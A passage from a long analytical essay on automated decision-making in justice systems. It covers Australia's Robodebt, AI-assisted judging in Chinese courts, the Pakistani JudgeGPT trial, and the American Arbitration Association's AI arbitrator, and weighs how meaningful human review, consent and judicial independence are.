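Being answerable can therefore mean paying for the harm, explaining the decision, risking one's job or being overruled. Phillips could not make Parlade pay, but he could ask a higher Nevada court to overrule her. The Australian government, by contrast, eventually paid Robodebt's victims, but for more than two years it kept using a method that the tribunal had rejected. For most people, a prompt reversal is worth more than compensation nine years later.

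*Phillips* also suggests one way automating a court could be worse than automating a welfare department. Robodebt's victims could bring a misfeasance claim because the people behind the scheme were ministers and civil servants. If a court's own software had averaged their incomes and judges had signed the orders without reading them, the reasoning in *Phillips* would have protected the judges. The victims would then have depended much more on appeals, so they would have needed an appeal judge able and willing to reject the formula itself.

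### A well-calibrated decision

European data protection law gives people a qualified right not to be subject to certain decisions that machines make alone. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, examines the possible justifications for such a right and finds none of them sufficient. He is writing about decisions that governments make in large numbers, such as those on welfare, bail and some sentencing questions, and he excludes much of what happens at trials. He also thinks machines are unsuited to decisions with an ethical element, which would leave many of a court's tasks to people.

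Huq argues that machine learning often makes fewer mistakes than people do at tasks both can perform, so a right to accuracy may favour the machine. On people's interest in taking part and giving their reasons, he points out that a hurried official who dislikes a claimant can humiliate her, and that an impersonal program might protect her dignity better. He adds that when the law is a fixed rule, most of what she might want to tell a human would make no difference.

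Some people object that machines do not give reasons or treat people as individuals. Huq replies that governments often act without giving reasons, that a program's designers build reasons into it beforehand, and that human judgment also relies on generalisations. He takes wider effects seriously, such as officials trusting computers too much or governments gaining power over citizens, but thinks audits and other checks would deal with them better than an individual right.

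Huq objects to human review partly because it can introduce more mistakes than it corrects. To use invented figures, suppose a program gets 2% of 10,000 decisions wrong, and a person who reviews them all gets 10% wrong. She corrects 180 of the program's 200 mistakes but reverses 980 of its 9,800 correct decisions, so the number of mistakes rises from 200 to 1,000. Huq cites studies in which probation officers made risk predictions less accurate by overriding them. Allowing only losers to appeal would not solve the problem, because people who rightly lost would appeal too. In Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong*, he gives the example of wealthy parents who get their children's deservedly low grades raised.

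Huq would instead give people a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision". At a minimum, the program must not rely on flawed training data and must meet the industry's usual standards. It should also satisfy the requirements of due process, privacy and equality. He discusses Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. Whether the system was flawed matters more to Huq than whether it made a mistake in her case. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* sums up his position as a right to better decisions, whether humans or machines make them.

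Robodebt used simple arithmetic rather than machine learning, so it does not refute Huq's claims about accuracy. In some ways it supports him. Anyone who had compared a few hundred averages with real payslips would have found the fault. The tribunal corrected individual debts while the department went on creating new ones, and only a challenge to the method itself ended the scheme. The Royal Commission recommended a consistent legal framework for automated decisions and a body to audit them, much as Huq would, and did not propose a ban.

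But Robodebt also shows that a right to a well-calibrated system gives people little protection if the agency judges its own calibration. The department had legal advice against income averaging but expected it to raise a lot of money. An ordinary recipient could not audit the system, but she could say that she had been out of work since January. Her case is a counterexample to Huq's point about fixed rules. The law fixed exactly which facts mattered, but she knew when she had earned her money and the department did not. Huq would tell the department to collect better data, which is the right long-term answer but does not help her before the department takes her tax refund.

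The arithmetic also changes when the program is bad. If all 10,000 debts are unlawful, a reviewer who is wrong 10% of the time reduces the errors from 10,000 to 1,000. Whether human review helps or harms therefore depends on the program's accuracy, which a government may not know or may prefer not to find out. Huq accepts that individual reviews can help to reveal faults in a system. They did so in Robodebt, but the department ignored the fault.

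### Who should hear the appeal

An appeal from a machine's decision has to be heard independently of those running the machine, but it is less clear that a human must hear it. A second program, written by another team from the text of the Social Security Act, would probably have rejected averaging too. But somebody has to commission and maintain that program, and if the department does so, it can alter the program after an unwelcome ruling. It had no such control over Carney. Governments can refuse to reappoint tribunal members, so this protection also depends on secure terms of office, but people can at least see when a member loses her post, whereas they may never learn that a program has been changed.

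This is an institutional reason for having a human hear appeals, and it might weaken if an independent court controlled the second program and published every change. It also gives little indication of how much a human reviewer would notice, which depends on the time and information she has.

The tribunal was independent in 2017, but its decisions were unpublished and did not stop the department from averaging other people's incomes. The Royal Commission recommended that officials tell senior staff about important tribunal decisions, and that the tribunal's successor publish first-instance welfare decisions that raise significant points of law. Publication would help other claimants and their lawyers, but many people never appeal. A woman who pays A$6,500 because she assumes the government must be right will be repaid only if a ruling in someone else's case also cancels her debt.

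## Chinese courts where software drafts and a judge signs

Australia's Robodebt software produced debts that no judge had considered. Chinese courts now use software at almost every stage of a case, but a judge has to sign each judgment and answer for it. That requirement looks like a remedy for Robodebt's failure, but how well it works depends on what the judge does before signing and who controls the software.

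### Similar cases, warnings and drafts

China's courts accepted about 37.5 million trial and enforcement cases in 2025, according to the Supreme People's Court (2026), the country's highest court. They began automating long before ChatGPT. *All Rise for the Honourable Robot Judge?* (Chesterman, 2022) describes software that shows a judge similar past cases before she decides. If her proposed outcome departs far from them, the system issues an "abnormal judgment warning". Suppose most courts have given about a year in prison for a broken nose, and she drafts a sentence of three months. The system would flag the difference without assessing whether the shorter sentence is right.

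Other tools recommend the outcome of a case. A court in Suzhou tried a "one-click" process that generated both the reasons and the sentence in simple criminal cases. Another program, Xiao Baogong, uses similar cases to suggest sentences to judges and prosecutors, who may reject them, according to the Vietnamese news site Báo Mới's *Nhìn từ mô hình AI góp phần tự động hóa hệ thống*. Shitong Qiao, a law professor at Duke University, thinks AI could help make sentences more consistent across China.

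In June 2024, the courts of Shenzhen, a technology centre of about 17 million people, introduced a system built on language models to help with filing, reviewing documents, hearings and drafting. According to *China's local judicial systems embrace AI to improve efficiency*, by the state news agency Xinhua, the system cut the time to prepare a document from an hour to less than five minutes. During a hearing, it records what the parties say and suggests points to clarify. Judge Fu Luqi told Xinhua that in one case it detected inconsistencies in loan agreements and interest rates, which led to further questions.

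Nearly all the figures on how well this works come from the courts or state media. Zheng's *AI helped Shenzhen judges handle cases 50% faster* reports the Shenzhen court's claim that its judges handled an average of 744 cases each in 2025, 249 more than in 2024. But the court has no comparison group of judges who worked without the software, so some of the increase may have other causes. The increase also implies 495 cases per judge in 2024, which is hard to reconcile with the figure of nearly 600 in Xinhua's report that year. And a count of finished cases doesn't show how many judgments were right or how often judges rejected a draft.

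Independent research covers much less. Liu and Li (2024), in *How do judges use large language models?*, studied a Shenzhen court and found that the judge first decides the outcome, the model then writes reasons for it, and the judge revises them. They think this may be the first court in the world to generate opinions systematically with a language model.

That makes the national figure for generative AI puzzling. *AI for China's Courts* (Sprick, 2026) quotes a 2023 report that 98% of Chinese courts used generative AI, over 97% used automatic searches for similar cases and 91% used sentencing tools. The generative AI figure probably includes much simpler software than Shenzhen's. All three figures are shares of courts that have a tool, even if their judges seldom use it.

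By September 2026 the Shenzhen system had assisted with more than 600,000 cases, and 23 courts in 11 provinces were trying it out, according to *深圳建成全球首个AI辅助审判系统* (2026), from the Chinese news account 百姓关注. The Supreme People's Court has also built the system's functions into a single platform that all the country's courts are to use.

### A rule that does not depend on the technology

The Supreme People's Court's *Opinions on Regulating and Strengthening the Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) allow AI to assist judges but never to decide for them, however far the technology advances. Judges may refuse to use AI, and whoever makes a decision remains responsible for it. Caixin's *Two Sessions* (2026) reports that the court's president, Zhang Jun, repeated in March 2026 that only judges can bear judicial responsibility. According to AsiaNews' *A Shenzhen tribunali più efficienti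 con l'AI*, guidelines that the Shenzhen court issued in April 2026 forbid using AI to issue final decisions and warn that judges may shift responsibility onto it.

On paper, this rule is stricter than Sir Geoffrey Vos's proposal for England, which would let a machine decide a case if both parties gave informed consent. The Chinese rule applies however good the software becomes, so it must rest on something other than the software's mistakes. The opinion mainly stresses who holds judicial power and who is accountable for using it.

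But the same opinion lets courts use the software's results for "judicial supervision and management" as well as for deciding cases. It lists warnings about unusual judgments under management, alongside the prevention of corruption. A judge who departs from the norm may therefore have to explain herself to a superior, and she may find it safer to agree with the software even though she is free to ignore it. Court leaders reviewed 14.2 million cases in 2025, and the new national platform is meant to let managers give warnings while a case is still going on.

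### A thousand decisions to approve

Vos thinks the hardest problem in this area is drawing the line between machine-made and machine-assisted decisions, because software can give advice much faster than a judge can check it. He mentions Chinese criminal sentencing and the American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator, both of which keep a human reviewer. If a judge is given 1,000 decisions, he says, economic and time pressures will "inevitably" lead her to approve what the machine recommends.

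Suppose the 1,000 decisions are parking claims with short files. To check each one, the judge has to read both sides' statements, look at the photographs, confirm that the cited cases support the draft and consider whether anything is missing. At twenty minutes each, this takes 333 hours, or more than eight 40-hour weeks. At an hour each, it takes 25 weeks. If the court gives her one week, she has 2.4 minutes per decision, which is enough to read a short draft but not the file behind it.

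The Shenzhen figures allow a similar estimate for real judges. A judge who works 220 eight-hour days has 1,760 hours a year. With 495 cases, she can spend about three hours and 33 minutes on each, including the hearing. With 744 cases, she can spend two hours and 22 minutes, or 71 minutes less. If the software saves her 55 minutes of drafting per case, it accounts for most of the difference, but only if she doesn't spend those 55 minutes checking the draft. Half an hour of checking per case would take 372 hours, about a fifth of her year, and would reduce the saving to 25 minutes. (This is rough, since judges have assistants, many cases need little work, and one case may need several documents.)

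A judge can still exercise judgment when signing a draft that someone else wrote. American judges regularly sign opinions that their clerks drafted. The signature reflects judgment if the judge knew enough to refuse the draft and was free to do so. By one test, her signature was a formality if she would also have signed an equally fluent draft that reached the opposite result.

The judges in Liu and Li's account seem to pass this test, because they choose the result before the model writes anything. But a judge also checks her decision by writing the reasons for it. Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman ask in *Law is vulnerable to AI influence; interface design can help* whether a judge who doesn't draft her own opinion is deciding at all. A judge who has to explain why she disbelieved the parking driver may notice that the company took its photograph a year before the driver parked. A model told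 to support her decision may leave out the date.

Liu and Li also argue that because the model's arguments always support the judge's first view, she can easily overlook a mistake that fits it. They expected this to reinforce judges' errors and biases. Their experiment with real judges gave mixed evidence, so the worry is reasonable but the effect is not established.

A sentencing program works in the opposite order. The judge sees the machine's figure first, and it may influence her even if she means to ignore it. Nielsen and colleagues cite a laboratory experiment by Holger Spamann and others in which an arbitrary number affected sentences at least as much as precedent did, but the experiment found no effect of precedent, so this is weaker evidence than it sounds.

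### How judges respond to advice

Studies of risk scores suggest that judges often ignore advice. In a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge received the Public Safety Assessment in some cases but not in others. This score estimates whether an arrested person will miss a court date or commit another crime if released. In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2023), Kosuke Imai and colleagues found that the score had little overall effect on the judge's decisions or on what the arrested people did afterwards. A later analysis of the trial, *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?*, found that the score did not significantly improve the accuracy of bail decisions, but that replacing the judge with the score or a language model would have reduced it.

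From 2011, Kentucky required judges to consider a risk score when setting bail. *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (Stevenson, 2018) found that bail practice changed at first, but judges gradually returned to their old habits.

Overriding a tool's advice doesn't improve a decision if the advice is good. Nielsen and colleagues cite a study by Victoria Angelova and others in which only around 10% of judges outperformed a risk tool. This supports Aziz Huq's objection that reviewers may reverse more correct decisions than wrong ones. It also suggests that a few judges have knowledge the tool lacks, which a court would lose if it abolished overrides.

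These results don't refute Vos, because a judge can ignore a risk score without extra work. But if she rejects a drafted judgment, she has to write another one, and perhaps explain to a supervisor why she is behind. A bail judge also sees the arrested person, whereas a judge with 1,000 drafts may see only the drafts. People may therefore give drafts too much weight even if they give risk scores too little.

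In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that require a person to oversee a government algorithm. He argues that people mostly cannot do the oversight these policies expect, and that the policies make it easier for governments to adopt faulty algorithms, because the overseer's presence reassures the public and gives the agency somebody to blame. Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, produce evidence that its form of oversight works, and get a democratic body's approval for the plan before anyone uses the algorithm.

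China's 2022 opinion would probably not satisfy him. It requires security and ethical reviews of the software but assumes a responsible judge can check the software's work.

The largest test of a language model with judges comes from Pakistan. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) randomly divided 1,559 trial judges into three groups. The first received JudgeGPT, an assistant built on Pakistani law, and training in how to use it. The second received JudgeGPT and a general course on technology and law. The third took only the general course. The first group used JudgeGPT about four times as much as the second.

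The researchers measured finished cases by district, so they compared districts with more of the specially trained judges to districts with fewer. They estimate that a district with a typical share of these judges resolved 1,848 more cases a year, an increase of 6.3%. Appeals fell slightly, and the quality of judges' writing held steady or improved slightly. The 6.3% increase is much smaller than the 50% that Shenzhen claims. The two figures are not directly comparable, since only some of the judges in each Pakistani district had the assistant, but the Pakistani estimate is more credible because it comes from a randomised experiment.

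The trial's productivity results are encouraging, but the trial doesn't show whether judges catch the assistant's mistakes. A low appeal rate is weak evidence that they do, because losers who can't afford a lawyer may not appeal, and those who do may not realise that the judgment misstates the law. The records of judges' chats with JudgeGPT are more informative. After the specific training, judges used it more for summarising and improving text, and less for open-ended legal questions, whose answers would have been harder for them to check. In China, by contrast, training in criminal-justice AI is neither mandatory nor systematic, according to Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government.

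### Making review work

A reviewer cannot check a draft properly without the original evidence. Nielsen and colleagues propose that software should highlight the important parts of a document instead of replacing it with a summary, so that the judge can still read what the software did not highlight. They would also show the judge several of the model's answers side by side, because an ordinary chatbot gives one confident answer even when it might have given a different one a minute later. They worry most about hard cases, because judges may turn to a model when they are unsure, and the model may be least reliable then.

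If the judge forms a view before she sees the machine's figure, the figure cannot anchor her. She could then ask the model for the best arguments for and against her view, to avoid the problem that Liu and Li describe. This would take more time than the present arrangement in Shenzhen, but it would restore some of the testing that a judge does when she writes the reasons herself.

A court can also test whether its judges are paying attention by planting wrong drafts among the real ones and counting how many the judges catch. Airport security services do the same with images of weapons in luggage scans. If a judge signed a planted draft, somebody would have to withdraw it before it took effect. A judge who approves every planted draft needs more time or fewer cases. If most judges approve most of them, the court should stop calling its decisions machine-assisted, because the software is making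 them.

A judge who doesn't have time to check every decision can check a sample properly, which is a good way to audit the system but does not give each party a judge's decision. Suppose the software gets 20 of 1,000 parking decisions wrong, and the judge spends an hour on each of 100 chosen at random. She has about an 87% chance of finding at least one mistake, and if a shared fault affected 5% of the decisions, she would almost certainly see it. But she would find only about two of the 20 mistakes, and the other 18 drivers would still have lost unless they appealed.

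None of this helps if overriding the software damages a judge's career, so supervisors should not hold overrides against her. The court should record overrides to learn about the software's faults, but it can hardly do that if it also uses the record to discipline the judges who point them out.

### Who sets the software

So far the software's mistakes have been accidental. But whoever controls it could also change the results of many cases on purpose.

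In China this control is central. The 2022 opinion tasks the Supreme People's Court with designing the courts' AI systems from the top, and requires developers to build "Core Socialist Values" into them. In November 2024 the court introduced its own language model, Faxin. Sprick reports that it was trained on four of the court's databases, including one that contains only selected and edited cases, and that it is marketed as having a "correct political orientation". The city governments of Beijing and Shenzhen have invested in Modelbest, the company that helped develop Faxin. A judge could therefore use Faxin in a citizen's lawsuit against Shenzhen, even though the city has invested in one of the model's developers.

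The courts' political dependence predates the software. Zhu (2026) explains in *2026 Supreme People's Court Work Report, Part II* that the Chinese system treats the courts as a subordinate part of government by the party and the state. The Supreme People's Court already guides lower courts through model cases, training and written interpretations, but judges have to apply this guidance, and they may misunderstand it or quietly resist it. A change to the software would take effect on the same day in every court that used it, and the judges might not know about the change.

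Central control can also help citizens. A judge whose career depends on county officials may hesitate to rule against them, and software from Beijing could back her if she did. It would not help someone challenging a policy that Beijing wants. In 2025, Chinese courts completed about 737,000 administrative cases, in which people challenge officials' decisions. These were only 2% of all completed cases, so a slight lean towards the government in them would hardly affect the system's overall accuracy.

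If the software were repaired so that it always reported its reasons truthfully, crude interference would be easy to see. An instruction to favour the tax office, for example, would have to appear among the reasons for a judgment. But someone could also edit the database to remove cases that taxpayers had won. The software would then cite only real cases, describe them correctly and report truthfully why it followed them. Each judgment would look sound, and a reviewer could discover the bias only by checking whether cases were missing.

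### Winter's argument and a reply

*The Challenges of Artificial Judicial Decision-Making for Liberal Democracy* (2022), by the legal scholar Christoph Winter, compares machines with real judges, not ideal ones, on equal treatment, transparency and judicial independence. Winter is fairly optimistic about equal treatment because he thinks developers have already built systems that would discriminate less than judges. He sees serious risks to transparency but also a benefit, because designing a system forces policymakers to choose openly between conflicting aims, such as jailing fewer people before trial and preventing more crime, whereas judges make such choices case by case and seldom state them.

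Judicial independence worries Winter most. As decisions move from human intuition to advanced AI, power may move away from the judiciary, which would threaten the separation of powers. He thinks that solutions to discrimination and opacity exist or are in sight, but that it is unclear how to protect independence. He does not rule out courts using such systems, but he wants researchers to work out the necessary political and legal institutions first.

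A defender of machine judges could reply that human judges are less independent than this suggests. In many countries the government chooses judges, and often promotes or reassigns them, so a judge who hopes for a better post has a reason to please whoever awards it. A program has no career to protect, and its code, instructions and case database could be public so that anyone could test it. A body independent of the government, with members from the courts, the opposition and the legal profession, could control the program and publish every change before it took effect. Citizens could then check that the program deciding their cases was the one they had examined, whereas they can't check a human judge for private pressure from a minister in the same way.

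This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that only a human can be independent. The independence argument for human judges depends on institutions, so better institutions could weaken it. But publishing a language model might not reveal a preference that its developers had trained into it, especially one that appears only in rare cases. The people running the system would also need money, computers and technical staff, which a government can withhold.

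A single system also concentrates the risk. Suppose a government pressures 1,000 judges, and each has a 10% chance of giving in. The government can expect to corrupt about 100 judges and a tenth of the cases. If one well-protected program decides every case instead, and the government has a 1% chance of capturing it, the expected share of corrupted cases falls to 1%. But capturing the program would corrupt every case, and no court would remain that could declare the capture unlawful. With human judges, about 900 would still decide independently, and some of them would hear the appeals.

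Assigning each case at random to one of several separately built programs would reduce this danger, but less so if the programs relied on the same case database or on models from the same company. A country could also keep human judges for cases against the government and let programs decide parking claims. A government has far more reason to capture a program that decides whether it may postpone an election than one that decides whether a driver owes £85.

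## The American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator: decisions by consent

In arbitration, the parties to a dispute agree to let a private person, the arbitrator, decide it, and courts enforce the arbitrator's award much as they enforce a judgment. The Australians who received Robodebt demands, by contrast, were not asked whether they wanted software to decide what they owed. If both sides in an arbitration knowingly choose a machine, the loser has much less reason to complain.

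On 3 November 2025 the American Arbitration Association, a not-for-profit body that has handled more than eight million cases since 1926, began to offer an "AI arbitrator". According to the association's *AAA-ICDR AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025), it would at first take only two-party construction disputes that an arbitrator could decide from documents, without a hearing.

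### A dispute over loose tiles

Suppose a tiling firm claims $20,000 from a building contractor, which refuses to pay because some of the tiles are loose. Under the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), the firm files its claim online and pays $2,500, which covers the association's fees and the human arbitrator's pay. The contractor has ten business days to agree to the process. If it refuses, the association refunds the $2,500, and the case goes to ordinary arbitration if the parties' contract provides for it.

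If the contractor agrees, the two sides take turns to submit arguments, photographs and legal authorities. The software summarises this material, and both sides can comment on the summaries. This is a sensible protection against hallucination, because the parties will notice if a summary gets the facts of their dispute wrong. It gives less protection against a misreading of the law. *AI Arbitrator*, a guide on the American Arbitration Association's website, explains that the parties never see the software's analysis of the main issues or its draft award.

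The software also picks the human arbitrator from the association's list, though either side can object to the choice on grounds such as bias. The arbitrator edits the software's summary of the issues and comments on its analysis of them. The software then drafts an award with brief reasons, which the arbitrator can approve, edit or rewrite. The arbitrator must issue the award within five business days of the deadline for the parties' comments, and after that can correct only minor mistakes such as typing and arithmetic errors.

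In its rules, the association asks the parties to consent to a "preliminary decision" by the AI, while on its website it states that a human always decides the outcome. Both could be true. Whether the result counts as a machine-assisted decision depends, as in Shenzhen, on how carefully the human checks the draft.

The association built the system with QuantumBlack, the AI arm of the consultancy McKinsey. It trained the software on more than 1,500 of its past construction awards and on examples that experts had labelled, according to the American Arbitration Association's *AAA-ICDR to Launch AI-Native Arbitrator, Transforming Dispute Resolution* (2025). An article in Law360 (2025) puts the number of awards at about 1,400 and notes that all came from cases without witnesses. Few other fields have such a collection, so it may be harder to extend the tool to them.

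### Claimed savings and few known cases

According to the association's own figures, the tool resolves cases 20–25% faster and cuts costs by 35–45%. In October 2025, before the launch, a leaflet from the American Arbitration Association (2025) already claimed savings of at least 35%, so that figure cannot have come from live cases.

The claims about speed are also hard to reconcile. The law firm Akin's *International Arbitration* (2026) reports that the association expects a typical small case to take 30 to 45 days instead of 60 to 75. That is a reduction of 40–50%, about twice the figure on the website. If both sides use all the time the rules allow, the contractor's response, the two main submissions and the tiling firm's reply take 40 business days, and the award takes five more. The case then lasts nine weeks, not counting the time for comments on the summaries. A fast result therefore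 depends largely on the parties filing early, which they could also do with a human arbitrator.

Few people seem to have used the tool at first. *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, reports that the tool had not produced an award by March 2026, partly because both sides have to agree to use it. By the autumn, the association had opened the tool to commercial disputes as well as construction, and it plans to add cases that involve several parties or more than one country. But the website that advertises the savings does not report how many awards the tool has produced or how often arbitrators change its drafts.

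The value limit is unclear too. Vos could not tell in August whether it was $25,000 or $50,000, and the February 2026 rules contain no limit. In practice, the fee sets a minimum claim size. The tiling firm would pay an eighth of its claim to file, and a firm with a $3,000 claim would have little reason to bother.

### Vos's two conditions

Since 2025, Sir Geoffrey Vos has argued that the public courts could also use machine-made decisions, but only if people give fully informed consent to giving up a human judge and Parliament first changes the law after a careful debate. In his April 2026 lecture, he said people should make that choice "with their eyes open". In August he added that the right to a human decision is so fundamental in criminal, civil, family and administrative cases that only legislation could alter it. He left open whether every case should keep a final appeal to a human.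 He also warned that in most countries nobody has yet built a suitable model, or tested one for reliability and bias.

Vos's main example is compensation for injuries. If a driver admits that she carelessly knocked down a cyclist and broke his leg, the court has to decide how much compensation he should get, mostly by comparing his injury with earlier awards. Le Club des Juristes thinks that a machine with access to those awards could do this almost mechanically. Vos expects that many claimants would rather have a figure in minutes, at little or no cost, than wait months or years for a judge. He suggests valuing shares in shareholder disputes as another early use.

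This is a good example for the broken leg but a weaker one for the cyclist's lost earnings, because somebody has to predict how long he would have kept working and whether he would have been promoted. The models that awarded more money against prestigious employers also show why Vos wants testing first.

A harder example is child custody, where Vos has revised his view and now accepts that some people may prefer a machine. Parents might have good reasons to, since a machine could decide before the school year starts and neither parent would have to describe the marriage to a stranger in court. But the person most affected is the child, who has not consented. Separated parents often settle custody without a judge, but in those cases both have accepted the arrangement itself. If they hand the decision to a machine, they have accepted only the method, and it may choose an arrangement that both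 think is bad for the child.

Consent also answers only some of the five reasons Vos gives for keeping humans in the justice system. People who have chosen a machine will probably have more confidence in it and find its decisions easier to accept, and lawyers can still explain the result to them. Vos would keep human judges for final appeals about basic rights, whatever people had chosen earlier. His remaining reason is that humans must develop legal principles as society changes, and two parties cannot consent to losing that on everyone else's behalf.

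### A machine tomorrow or a judge in 41 weeks

Suppose the court offers the parking driver a machine's decision tomorrow or a judge's decision after the median wait of 41 weeks. If she chooses the machine, has she chosen freely?

A choice between poor options can still be valid. A patient with appendicitis has no good alternative to surgery, but her consent still counts, and the surgeon did not cause the appendicitis. The state's position is more awkward because the government that would offer the machine also decides how much money the courts get. If many people choose the machine only because the wait for a judge is long, ministers have less reason to shorten it. But each person who chooses the machine leaves the judges with one fewer case, so people who want a judge should get one sooner, provided the government doesn't then cut the number of judges. A statute could set the same fee for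 both routes and a maximum wait for a human hearing.

In April, Vos predicted that the parties' agreement would "rapidly become automatic" once they saw how much faster and cheaper machines were. He may mean only that nearly everyone will choose machines. But people who agree automatically, as they do to a website's terms, usually haven't thought about it, so their consent is hard to call fully informed.

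To give informed consent, the tiling firm would need to know how often the arbitrators change the AI's drafts, and whether small subcontractors do better or worse than they do when humans decide without AI. The association could collect both figures. Until it publishes them, the firm is relying on the association's reputation and claimed savings.

A company with many disputes can learn more about how the AI arbitrator decides than a company with one. In March 2026 the American Arbitration Association (2026) launched a "Resolution Simulator", which shows one party how the system might decide its case. This is a modest version of the advance rulings in Kieffaber's imaginary republic, and it could persuade people to settle hopeless cases. But a large contractor could also try several versions of its argument, keep the one that works best and then propose the AI arbitrator to a tiling firm that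 has never used either tool. The tiling firm would then consent without the contractor's rough idea of what to expect.

### Consent in the small print

Gitman, an official of the association, told a webinar about using the AI arbitrator, "No one can force you to do it" (Mayer Brown, 2025). This is mostly true for now. Even if the contract between the tiling firm and the contractor requires arbitration with the association, either can refuse the AI arbitrator and have an ordinary arbitration.

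The position is less clear if the contract itself names the AI arbitrator. Quinn Emanuel notes that parties can agree to it before any dispute exists, so a contractor could put it in the standard terms that every subcontractor signs. The rules give a respondent ten days to agree after a claim arrives, but they also treat agreement to the AI arbitrator as agreement to the rules. A court might have to decide whether a subcontractor who signed such a clause could still withdraw its consent.

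Consumers and employees have even less room to bargain. For decades, American companies have put arbitration clauses in their standard contracts, along with promises not to join a class action. The US Supreme Court struck down a Californian law against such promises in 2011. Lawyers responded by filing hundreds or thousands of individual arbitrations at once. National Law Review's *Mass Arbitration Is Not Slowing Down* (2026) reports that the association received about 280,000 of these demands in 2024 and just under 105,000 in 2025. The company pays most of the filing fee, which can be about $2,000 per case, so 1,000 claims can cost it $2 million before an arbitrator reads any of them.

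A company in that position would gain a great deal from a cheap AI arbitrator. The association does not offer its own for consumer disputes, but many of them would fit its documents-only format. Under the association's 2025 consumer rules, an arbitrator decides claims of $25,000 or less from documents alone unless the arbitrator thinks a hearing is necessary, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *AAA Unveils Significant Revisions to Consumer Arbitration Rules* (2025). Previously, either party could insist on a hearing.

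A customer who ticks a box to open a phone account has not given fully informed consent to have an AI arbitrator decide a dispute three years later. A better rule would count only consent given after the dispute has arisen, when people know what is at stake and can refuse without losing the phone. A cheap AI arbitrator might still suit many of them, because a customer with a $200 complaint will rarely hire a lawyer, and a quick decision on the documents may be the only one she can realistically get.

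### When the loser won't pay

An arbitrator cannot seize money, so if the contractor loses and refuses to pay, the tiling firm has to ask a court to enforce the award. When the loser's property is abroad, the court usually applies the New York Convention of 1958, a treaty under which countries enforce foreign arbitration awards. The treaty lets a court refuse if enforcement would violate the country's public policy. Vos thinks this possibility may make machine-made awards less attractive, and he points to similar grounds in English and Australian law for challenging awards. Akin adds that the Convention covers awards "made by arbitrators", and a loser might argue that software is not an arbitrator.

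A contractor who chose the process has a weak argument that it offends public policy. But its consent does not settle the matter, because public policy protects the public as well as the parties. A court would not enforce an award that ordered somebody to pay a bribe, even if both sides had agreed to arbitrate. An accurate award for unpaid tiling, however, seems unlikely to harm any public interest, especially when a human has signed it.

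Losing parties have already challenged awards over AI use they had not agreed to. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* describes *LaPaglia v. Valve* as an early test. The plaintiff accused one of the association's arbitrators of using ChatGPT to decide a dispute in 2024, before the AI arbitrator existed. In Quebec, a court has annulled an award because of how the arbitrator used AI.

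Law360 expects challenges to awards from the new system to depend on issues that courts already examine, including whether the human arbitrator exercised independent judgment. A lack of independent judgment seems a stronger argument for the contractor than public policy. The contractor agreed to a machine's preliminary decision and a human's review, so it did not get the agreed process if the arbitrator signed the draft unread. A more accurate machine would not remove this complaint, because even a correct award would lack the agreed review.

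But the contractor would find it very hard to prove. It never sees the draft, so it cannot compare the draft with the award. Under the American Arbitration Association rules, it has also agreed not to call the arbitrator or the association's staff as witnesses, and not to hold the arbitrator or the association liable. The association could reduce the problem by giving both sides the draft once the award is final. An unchanged draft would not prove that nobody had checked it, since some drafts will be right. But after several hundred cases, the share of unchanged drafts would give future parties a much better idea of what they were choosing.

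### Cases that never reach a judge

The rules also require the association to keep each case confidential. This suits the contractor, which may not want other customers to hear about its tiles. But other builders cannot learn from confidential awards what the law requires, and later courts cannot follow them.

If Mr Beavis and the parking company had agreed to let an AI arbitrator decide, the Supreme Court could not have used his case to develop the law. But few cases change a legal rule, so AI arbitrators could probably decide thousands of ordinary parking claims without much harm to the law.

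The danger is greater if almost every case of one type disappears from the courts. Nobody knows beforehand which claim will raise a new point of law, and a company that expects to lose an important case has good reason to keep it private. Ordinary arbitration already takes some cases out of court, but the $2,500 fee and the need to find an arbitrator limit how many small disputes it handles. A nearly free AI arbitrator would remove both limits.

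The association trained its software on awards that human arbitrators had reasoned out. If the software drafts most future awards, later versions will have fewer new human decisions in construction law to learn from, and may simply repeat the opinions of the arbitrators whose awards trained the first version.

None of this requires a ban on private decisions. The association could publish awards without the parties' names, as the Royal Commission recommended for important welfare decisions in Australia. A statute could let either party, or the machine, send a new question of law to a court. The parties would lose some privacy and speed, which is reasonable if they want courts to enforce their awards.

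### Dropping the human

Vos sees no obvious reason of principle to stop competent commercial parties from agreeing to a machine's decision without a human arbitrator. The main argument for allowing this is cost, since the arbitrator's fee comes out of the $2,500. If a decision by machine alone cost $50, the firm with the $3,000 claim could afford to bring it. Aziz Huq's argument that reviewers may reverse more correct decisions than wrong ones also applies here, so in some disputes the parties might be paying the arbitrator for a worse result.

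Vos points out that people already accept something similar on eBay, which resolves 60 million disputes a year, 90% of them reportedly without any human involvement. But software can resolve a dispute without deciding who was right, by prompting the seller to offer a refund. A buyer who loses a dispute over a £15 lamp may also accept the result only because it isn't worth fighting. Still, the example shows that many people prefer a quick answer to a judge when the sum is very small.

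David Lat, an American lawyer and legal commentator, would go further and have AI decide traffic cases, with an appeal to a human. This would largely remove consent, because the driver did not agree to let the state charge her with speeding. The appeal would replace it, and in one respect this is better than consent in advance, since she can read the machine's decision and its reasons before choosing whether she wants a human.

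Letting a machine decide first would also save judges a lot of time. If 10,000 drivers contest their tickets and each hearing takes 15 minutes, judges spend 2,500 hours on hearings. If a machine decides first and one driver in ten appeals, they spend 250. But the saving depends on most drivers not appealing, and some of those who don't appeal will have good cases, as many of Robodebt's victims did.

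The terms of the appeal therefore matter. If the driver has to pay a fee, take a day off work and show that the machine made a mistake, only confident people with time and money will reach a human. If she can ask for a human with one click, for free, and the judge hears her case from the beginning and gives the machine's decision no weight, her right is close to the one she has now. More drivers would then appeal, and the court would save less.

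## Experiments on whether people feel fairly heard by a machine

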